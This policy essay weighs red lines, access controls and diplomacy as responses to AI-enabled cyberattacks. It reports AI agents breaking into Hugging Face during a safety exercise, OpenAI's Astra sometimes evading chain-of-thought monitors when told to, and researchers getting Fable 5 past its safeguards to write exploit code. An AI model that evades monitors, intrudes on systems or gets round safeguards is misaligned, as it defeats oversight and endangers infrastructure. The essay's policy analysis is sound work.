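The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, focused on AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the resulting statement in Chinese and English. The signatories forecast that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, or by about April 2027. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action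 could keep it from spreading across society.

The forecast assumes that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and raises the harm a skilled attacker can do. Work that used to take specialists weeks is now within reach of anyone who can use certain frontier systems. The signatories said, for example, that shutting down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control once required a well-resourced group. But the forecast will be hard to score because they did not say which state-level capabilities they meant. A lone criminal who used a model to find one zero-day in a popular browser might satisfy it, as might a gang that blacked out a city, and the two cases would call for very different policies.

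The signatories mostly recommend preparation. They want governments to protect critical infrastructure and learn to evaluate the attack capabilities of frontier systems for themselves. Governments and developers should together set thresholds at which a model must be tested and, where warranted, delayed before wider release. The signatories want these thresholds in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and consider delays especially important for open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. They add that a delay need not be permanent. In the meantime, developers should give vetted defenders early access so they can fix flaws, and should check the identity of anyone using the most capable models.

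The London statement neither repeats nor withdraws the 2024 Beijing prohibition, and it does not use the term "red line". In practice, though, its advice is incompatible with the prohibition. Giving defenders early access to a model with advanced attack capabilities assumes that such a model is allowed to exist, and the Beijing line prohibits it. The signatories did not explain the difference. They may have concluded that the technology had overtaken the prohibition, or they may have chosen to deal with the most urgent problem first.

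The London statement also covers fewer kinds of attacker than the Beijing red line. It concerns non-state actors, whom the Chinese version published by Tsinghua University defines as those acting without a government's authorisation. Military hacking units fall outside that definition, but the Beijing red line does not exclude them.

### Who has signed

The Beijing signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed, and his academy was a partner in the meeting. The organisers say that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines to them the next day, but expressing enthusiasm does not commit an official to anything. Tsinghua University's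 *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio and Russell among the London signatories, along with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua.

The Global Call is much larger. It had about 200 signatories when it began, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, and by the summer of 2026 it listed more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations. They include people with senior jobs at the companies that a capability ban would restrict:

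- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders
- Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind
- Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic

They signed as individuals, and none of the three companies is on the campaign's list of organisations. On the Chinese side, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Yi Zeng signed, and so did several institutions, including the Beijing Academy, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai. Z.ai's signature is notable because it publishes open-weight models, and "uncontrolled release" would probably cover publishing the weights of a model with the forbidden capabilities. But signing committed Z.ai to the general idea of red lines, not to that example.

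These signatories make it difficult to dismiss red lines as a Western project or as the work of people who do not understand the technology. They are much weaker evidence that governments would accept a ban, because no government has signed and the politicians on the list are mostly former presidents and ministers, or members of parliaments.

### Has somebody already crossed the line?

Critics can object that the Beijing line, read literally, describes systems that may already exist. The London signatories themselves wrote that frontier systems can find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Whether a current system could cause "serious financial losses" on its own depends on a dollar threshold, which the line doesn't set, and on test results that are still disputed. The line has probably been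 crossed if a few million dollars is enough, but that is much harder to argue if the threshold is GovAI's $100 billion.

A ban that took effect after AI systems had become capable of attacking critical systems would require companies to withdraw models that customers already rely on, and it could do nothing about downloaded copies. It would also take tools away from defenders, and an exemption for those tools would be difficult to write.

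One reply is that the line was never meant to be a finished rule. The Beijing scientists called their list non-exhaustive and asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. This fairly answers the complaint about vague wording but not the one about timing, because two years later the London signatories described the risk as imminent and there was still no agreed figure.

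The Venice statement suggests a way to protect defensive tools. If developers have to show that a system *will not* cross the line, an authority could judge the system with its safeguards switched on, and a model that finds flaws but reliably refuses to attack would pass. But those refusals may not be reliable, since the London signatories called current safeguards "far from adequate" and anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can try to remove them.

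The Global Call responds by proposing to prohibit only uncontrolled release, which would let security teams keep their tools. The campaign also cites OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company is to halt development of a model with a critical level of attack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under this approach, the prohibition lasts until the safeguards are ready. This narrower prohibition is probably the most workable version, but it gives up part of the original argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. To prevent accidents of that kind, a ban would have to cover building the system or at least running it.

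Supporters also point to precedent. States agreed to ban biological weapons during the Cold War, and the *Global Call* notes that the chemical weapons treaty's oversight body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The campaign adds that smaller states and civil society produced a treaty against landmines without the largest military powers. Landmines are an awkward comparison, because a country that joins can destroy its own mines whatever the great powers do. A capability ban without the United States and China would not cover the countries that produce most frontier models, and a model released in either could reach the rest of the world the same day.

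China may be especially hard to persuade. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In talks between the two governments in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. By May 2026, alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model had made both governments more willing to talk about an emergency channel, but not about a ban.

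### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call asks governments to agree on operational red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. In its own list of next steps, the campaign hopes for something more modest by that date, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement from willing states that starts work on a treaty. Either would only begin negotiations, which usually take years.

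As of late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign asked for and were very unlikely to do so in the five weeks left. The closest equivalent to the ministerial statement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September with the support of 22 political leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when systems cross defined thresholds. But the call is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not start treaty negotiations, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

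Two days later the Security Council discussed AI. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, advised the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He may have avoided cyberattacks because a ban on biological weapons already exists, whereas most major powers want to keep some ability to attack computer networks.

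On 24 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly will consider it in December. The draft is about support for the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI governance, not red lines, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the text also explicitly excludes military uses.

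American opposition is the largest obstacle. The campaign counts Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but American diplomats have taken nearly the opposite position. In February the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the UN's scientific panel, which has no regulatory power, and the American representative said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026).

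Other dates have moved back too. The campaign had hoped the Global Dialogue would include red lines in its July outcome document, and the Dialogue next meets in 2027. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that on 21 November states gave themselves until 2028 to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, without settling whether it would be binding. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they meet that deadline, the framework would arrive about seven months after the London forecast period ends.

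## Restricting access to capable models instead of banning them

The case for access controls rests on a prediction that models able to attack critical systems will exist whatever any one company or government decides. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic forecast that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as its own Mythos and could release them without safeguards. If so, abandoning such a model would delay attackers by a year at most and deprive defenders of its use for the same period. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells these models, but its rivals' progress gives the forecast some support.

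Defenders want the models because they can use them to find the same flaws an attacker would. Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for security. The maintainers have since repaired the flaw, which let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. Under a capability ban, Anthropic would not have built the model, and the flaw might still be there. An attacker gains nothing from finding a flaw after the maintainers have repaired it and users have installed the repair, so defenders benefit greatly from searching first.

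In the hypothetical blackout, the developer finishes its model in January. Under access controls, it would give the model to the companies that write the grid's software before selling it to anyone else, and they might repair the flaw that the agent would have used in October. The criminals could still open an account in June, but their version would refuse to break into networks. They might get in anyway through a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw. Access controls therefore make the blackout less likely but don't rule it out, which is less than advocates of a red line usually want.

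### How a developer controls access

The developer tests the model against a threshold for attack capability. If the model crosses it, the developer can withhold the model or sell a version that refuses most cyber work. Anthropic did the latter on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

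The refusals come partly from training and partly from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them should reach only those requests. The drawback is that the classifiers sometimes block ordinary programmers' debugging as if it were an attack.

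Next the developer decides who may use the model with fewer blocks. Anthropic's current scheme dates from October 2026, when it merged two earlier programmes into three tiers, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the conditions:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
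- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individuals cannot apply, and Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for a small group authorised to test power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and the like, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

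Anthropic also tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber challenges, five times each at every access level. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same each time, so the protection comes almost entirely from the safeguards and the check on who is asking. An impostor who passes that check, or a thief who steals a member's login, could get Red Team Access and with it a model that completed about two-thirds of these attempts.

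The developer therefore has to keep monitoring use after it grants access. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Baldoni (2026) points out in *Fighting AI with AI* that a company hosting an agent may be able to restrict or stop it, which a government usually cannot do. He wants governments to set out in advance when providers may revoke access or suspend an agent. In the hypothetical case, a provider that was monitoring use could have stopped the October attack halfway. A conduct ban provides no way to stop an attack in progress, and neither do access controls once the attackers have downloaded their own copy of the model.

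Finally, the developer widens access as defenders repair their systems and the model's safeguards improve. The timing of this step is the hardest to judge because an early release helps attackers, but a delay harms defenders who are still unprotected.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice of partners made sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects every hospital that installs it, including those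 outside the project.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Outsiders cannot check most of that count, because publishing the details before users install repairs would help attackers. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives more detail about open-source software. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real flaws but rated only 62.4 percent as serious, so the model's raw totals considerably overstate the number of serious flaws.

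Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to its maintainers, who had patched 75. The count was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and Anthropic thought its count had missed some patches. But it also admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

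The totals were much higher by October. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500. Anthropic or its partners had rated more than 33,000 of them serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws, and notes that only 33 organisations supplied data. The ratio suggests that the programme finds flaws far faster than anyone fixes them, but it does not show what share remains dangerous, because one patch can repair several flaws and minor ones can wait. Utilities must also install a patch before it protects them.

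Most operators of critical infrastructure were not in the first group. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and said the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic widened access again in August through security companies, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that it also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers. The October tiers should admit many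 more, but a small water company still has to hear of the programme, apply, pay and know what to do with the results.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same measures in a different order. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of its safety framework, roughly the ability to break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had already paused some training for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its systems, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under stricter safety and security requirements.

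OpenAI then released Astra to the public but limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, were to get access next. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on 1 September the company declined to give a date for the general release, which came two days later. Anthropic had waited about two months after announcing Mythos Preview before selling a public model of that class, whereas defenders had no comparable head start with Astra. OpenAI's approach therefore relied more heavily on the public version's safeguards working well.

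In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can still try a hundred prompts. OpenAI also uses classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and monitors that can stop an agent in the middle of a task. The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found Astra more likely to respect security restrictions, so the company may have needed the monitors less. Still, monitoring makes it tolerable to sell such a model widely, and chain-of-thought monitoring became weaker as the model became more capable.

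OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the reported tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Nobody outside the company had to agree to that decision, although a government could have reached the same one.

### The US suspension of June 2026

The US government intervened in Anthropic's case three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

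The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other laboratories could repeat the test. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) adds that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

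The order's legal basis was export control law. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department cited both a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that military intelligence users in such countries might deploy the models. But the order required a licence for every foreign person, including, for example, a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that no precedent exists for using these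 grounds to impose such a broad requirement.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats controlled technology "released" to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Harvard essay suggests the department might reply that a rival could copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers, but argues that this reply would be weak. A customer sued on 23 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which two Democrats and two Republicans signed, asked whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress that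 such letters needed no review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and quick warning of misuse. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for judging either.

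The suspension was a crude access control. Trusted defenders lost Mythos 5, and the foreign ones waited longest to get it back, while the weaker models that could produce the same demonstration stayed on sale. The suspension did show that a government can switch off a hosted model worldwide within hours. A government that wants to limit access by country will need providers to know who their users are, and Anthropic did not know this.

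### Which countries get protection

Many governments were unhappy with Glasswing for a different reason. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) objects that American companies had given access mainly to American technology firms and banks, excluding most of the world's governments and central banks. Those countries run much of the same software and face the same attackers. They could come to depend on American firms for their security, with no say in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

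The companies can fairly reply that they have to be selective, because giving a model to every government would also give it to every government's hackers. When a vendor in California repairs a flaw, the repair also reaches its customers in Nairobi. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and OpenAI offered its own restricted cyber model to the European Commission. But software used in only one country, such as a local hospital records system, benefits little, because no vendor in California will repair it. Because the US government helps vet access to the top tier, a foreign grid operator may also need its approval to test its own network with the least restricted model.

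Chatham House advises middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and Kenya, to bargain together. They could share threat information through their existing network on AI risks, build rapid response teams, and use their bargaining power as customers. A country could instead align with the United States or China in the hope of favourable treatment, but Chatham House warns that this would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

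The weakest operators may be unable to use capable models even if they have access to them. In August 2026 more than 100 firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter that asked governments and companies to supply infrastructure operators with advanced AI, repair dangerous flaws faster and spend more on defence. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) notes that the letter committed no money. Wolfgang Goerlich, a security specialist at IANS, pointed out that no hospital or water utility had signed. His colleague Summer Craze Fowler asked who at a local water company would build the controls such a model needs. The theory behind access controls assumes that defenders can use the head start they are given, and it has a serious problem if the weakest cannot.

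### How long the head start lasts

A developer of open-weight models can end the head start by publishing a model of equal ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A lag of that length, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, would end between August and November. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months runs from December 2026 to June 2027 and concerns other companies' models in general. Kimi matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, but those flaws were simple, so the result does not show that Kimi is as capable as Mythos 5.

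Supporters of access controls can accept all this, because they never claimed that the controls would keep the capability secret for good. A delay of a few months may be plenty for a web browser that updates itself. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. But the delay may be nearly useless to a utility that must test every patch before installing it on running equipment. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations predict that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers with AI will find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The delay is therefore a reason to use access controls for widely used, quickly updated software, and a reason not to rely on them for old industrial systems, which include many of the systems a red line is meant to protect.

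Governments could lengthen the head start by requiring developers to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models. That would require cooperation from China, where several leading open-weight models are developed, so access controls would then need almost as much diplomacy as a capability ban.

### Who can change the rules

Companies can also loosen voluntary limits whenever they judge it safe or profitable. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. Seven days later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Fable 5 blocks most cyber work, and the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test its safeguards, so the release was not strictly a reversal. But Anthropic chose the release date itself, and a competitor under more financial pressure could decide differently.

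Anthropic agrees that voluntary limits are not enough and wants strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. The American framework is voluntary on paper, since the executive order of 2 June only invites developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. However, Kessler told Congress that companies that ignored this route now knew his bureau had other tools. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, and that OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. Companies would find these arrangements harder to abandon than a promise on their websites, though a president could change them more easily than a law.

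### What an international version would need

To turn these programmes into a common rule, states would need a shared test for dangerous models, run by someone other than the developer. They would need to agree how long developers must hold back open-weight models that fail the test. They would also need a procedure for emergency suspensions that gives reasons and allows an appeal, which the June order did not do.

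Vetting users would be the hardest part. A Kenyan power company could ask its government to vouch for it, and an American provider could accept that. The same arrangement with China would require Anthropic to give its least restricted model to a Chinese grid operator on the word of a government that Western agencies accuse of hacking American utilities. Beijing would have similar doubts about American applicants for a Chinese model. As a compromise, the two sides might share the discovered flaws and the patches instead of the models. This would protect the grid operator, although either government might still suspect the other of keeping the best flaws for itself.

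The scientists' London statement of April 2026 comes closest to an international proposal, because it called for a legal compact on testing and delaying models. Türkiye suggested "responsible access" at the UN's Global Mechanism, but its proposal was voluntary and much vaguer. Anthropic has said that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over work like Glasswing's, and Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to adopt compatible protocols for containing dangerous agents. An arrangement among allies would be far easier to negotiate than a universal one. But it would be the kind of "small circle" China has objected to, and a programme whose top tier Washington helps to vet is already one.

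## Relying on talks, deterrence and defence instead of a prohibition

Distrust between Washington and Beijing would make it hard to share access to capable models, and it also leads some analysts to reject international limits on AI altogether. They think a prohibition would restrain only the countries that obey it, and that a government protects its citizens better by staying ahead in the technology, threatening retaliation and repairing its own systems. Some of their arguments are strong against a capability ban but very weak against a conduct ban.

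### Cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China supports international controls on AI because it intends to cheat. They say that US law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that the Chinese side did not. China is also behind in frontier models and the chips that run them, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published the paper in July.

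In the hypothetical case, a capability ban would stop an American developer from finishing its model in January, while a Chinese laboratory might finish a similar one in secret. The grid would be in as much danger as before, and the utility would no longer have the American model to search for its flaws. Dodge and Hochberg add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this point.)

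R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", describes two ways a treaty can hurt the countries that keep it. A rival can withdraw, as Japan did in 1934 from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. When Japan began to build freely, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that no longer applied to it. A rival can also stay in and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

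These precedents are weaker evidence against a prohibition than they seem. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have saved the treaty. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention did not take away a weapon it wanted to keep. Frontier models differ because companies and defenders depend on them. A country that gave them up while its rival kept them would lose a great deal, so the risk of cheating is a serious objection to a capability ban.

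The objection is much weaker against a conduct ban. A government that promises not to black out foreign cities keeps its models, its security researchers and its spies. If a rival breaks the same promise, the victim will notice the blackout, even if it struggles to prove who caused it, and can drop its own restraint in response. The honest party loses only what it might have gained by attacking first. Promises from China can also have some value. Its theft of trade secrets seemed to taper off in the year after the 2015 pledge, although China-US Focus notes that the decline may have started earlier.

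### A technological lead

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI talks with China, said on 20 November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a wide and growing American lead in AI would bring Beijing to an agreement. Beijing would fear American AI enough to want the agreement, and fear detection and reprisal enough to keep it. He puts China about eight months behind the United States and thinks much tighter chip controls could stretch this to 18 or 24 months, since China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as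 American firms this year.

Dodge and Hochberg also want to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, but without aiming for an agreement. They admit that the current controls are sometimes evaded. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to rent such chips through cloud services.

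A national lead in AI helps defenders, who can look for flaws before a rival has an equally good model. But like the head start from access controls, it does little for a utility that is slow to install patches. It also doesn't protect against attacks involving the leading country's own models. The criminals in the hypothetical case could have bought access to an American model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

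Relying on the American lead to get an agreement is risky, and it is unclear whether the lead makes China more willing to negotiate. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported Bessent's view that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. But McGuire writes that China had long sought such a dialogue, so fear of Mythos cannot be the whole explanation. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* writes that China also feels a renewed urgency to develop comparable offensive tools. China Books Review predicts that China will see stricter chip controls as a violation of the status quo that began with the Busan summit in October 2025, so the pressure McGuire recommends could also make Beijing less willing to talk. McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but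 expects superior American models to catch violations later, without explaining how they would find hidden ones.

### States want to keep their own operations

Even if no one cheated, governments might refuse to sign a prohibition because they value their own ability to attack. McGuire calls the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", since he sees no other military capability for which the United States and China would give up the advantages of AI. The Ukrainian blackouts, Stuxnet and the reported American tools in the Russian grid suggest that states want to be able to commit sabotage.

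This is a different claim from the one in Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* The two researchers, then at West Point, name four obstacles, and unwillingness is not among them:

- States cannot measure each other's strength. They can count warheads, but anyone can copy or rebuild malicious code, and many tools work only against one particular target.
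- Nobody can predict the military effect of new techniques, so an agreement could be out of date almost as soon as states signed it.
- Monitoring would mean opening government networks to inspection, or spying on them in a way that could look like preparation for an attack.
- Punishment requires confidence about who broke the rules and a response in proportion to damage that may have been entirely virtual.

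Two governments that sincerely wanted an agreement would still face these problems, though they might solve some of them. If neither wanted to give anything up, no technical advance would help. Most of these problems also concern arsenals. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports a study by Helene Pleil and her colleagues, who agree that traditional arms control does not fit cyber tools. Pleil suggests sanctions for certain uses instead. That would make a ban on conduct more practical than a ban on capabilities, but it would not make states want one.

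The claim that states will never give up their cyber operations is probably too broad. Most of what they do in foreign networks is spying, which a ban on disrupting hospitals would not affect. They are much less likely to give up access to an enemy's power grid, because they want that access for a future war.

In *Confidence Building Measures* (2018), Borghard and Lonergan prefer confidence-building measures for cases where arms control is "a bridge too far". These measures, such as regular contact, reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

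### Deterrence and defence

A government can threaten retaliation without other states' agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* recommends that the United States declare that it will no longer tolerate access to systems with "zero espionage value", where an intruder could only be preparing to harm civilians. It compares such intrusions by Chinese cyber units to soldiers physically preparing to sabotage a power station, which it says Americans would never accept.

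This is a red line in the older sense of one state's warning to another, but it still relies on shared rules. The institute supports the threat by pointing out that every UN member, including China, has affirmed the norm against harming civilian infrastructure. A threat that enforces a rule the other side has accepted is easier to justify to allies than one that only protects American interests. The threat would be even easier to justify if the United States could say that it keeps out of other countries' grids.

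Retaliation, like the punishment behind a conduct ban, does little to deter well-hidden criminals or an agent that breaks in by mistake. Defence works against both, because a repaired flaw keeps out intelligence officers, gangs and runaway agents, and a utility does not need to know which of them might attack. This is the most convincing part of the case against relying on a prohibition. Defence has practical limits, since maintainers already receive reports of flaws faster than they can repair them, and small utilities may lack the staff to use better tools. But a government can strengthen defences and also accept a ban. Pawlak and Géry's proposed treaty would make security standards one of its main duties.

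### Talks that are not negotiations

Technical talks are an option between a treaty and no cooperation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want American and Chinese specialists to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce risks. The topics would include AI that enables cyberattacks and AI errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions, and they would not discuss export controls, China's open-weight models or Chinese access to American models.

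Supporters of relying on talks, deterrence and defence borrow the idea of parallel action from Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would make its own AI safer because that serves its own interests, whatever the other did. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that this modest approach may not be enough.

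MacCarthy and Schonander are not quite consistent about red lines. They say that red lines might enter the dialogue eventually, once some trust exists, but conclude that the parties should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". They contrast their view with more ambitious ones, quoting McGuire on agreements that would constrain China's AI and, modestly, America's, and objecting that this treats the talks as a negotiation. In his own essay, however, McGuire says that an effective agreement is unattainable for now, and that Trump's goal in Beijing should be to create the conditions for one later. Like them, he wants a dialogue confined to safety, with export controls left out. They disagree because McGuire would use those controls alongside the dialogue to force a change in Beijing's position, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander do not want safety talks to serve as a means of limiting Chinese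 models.

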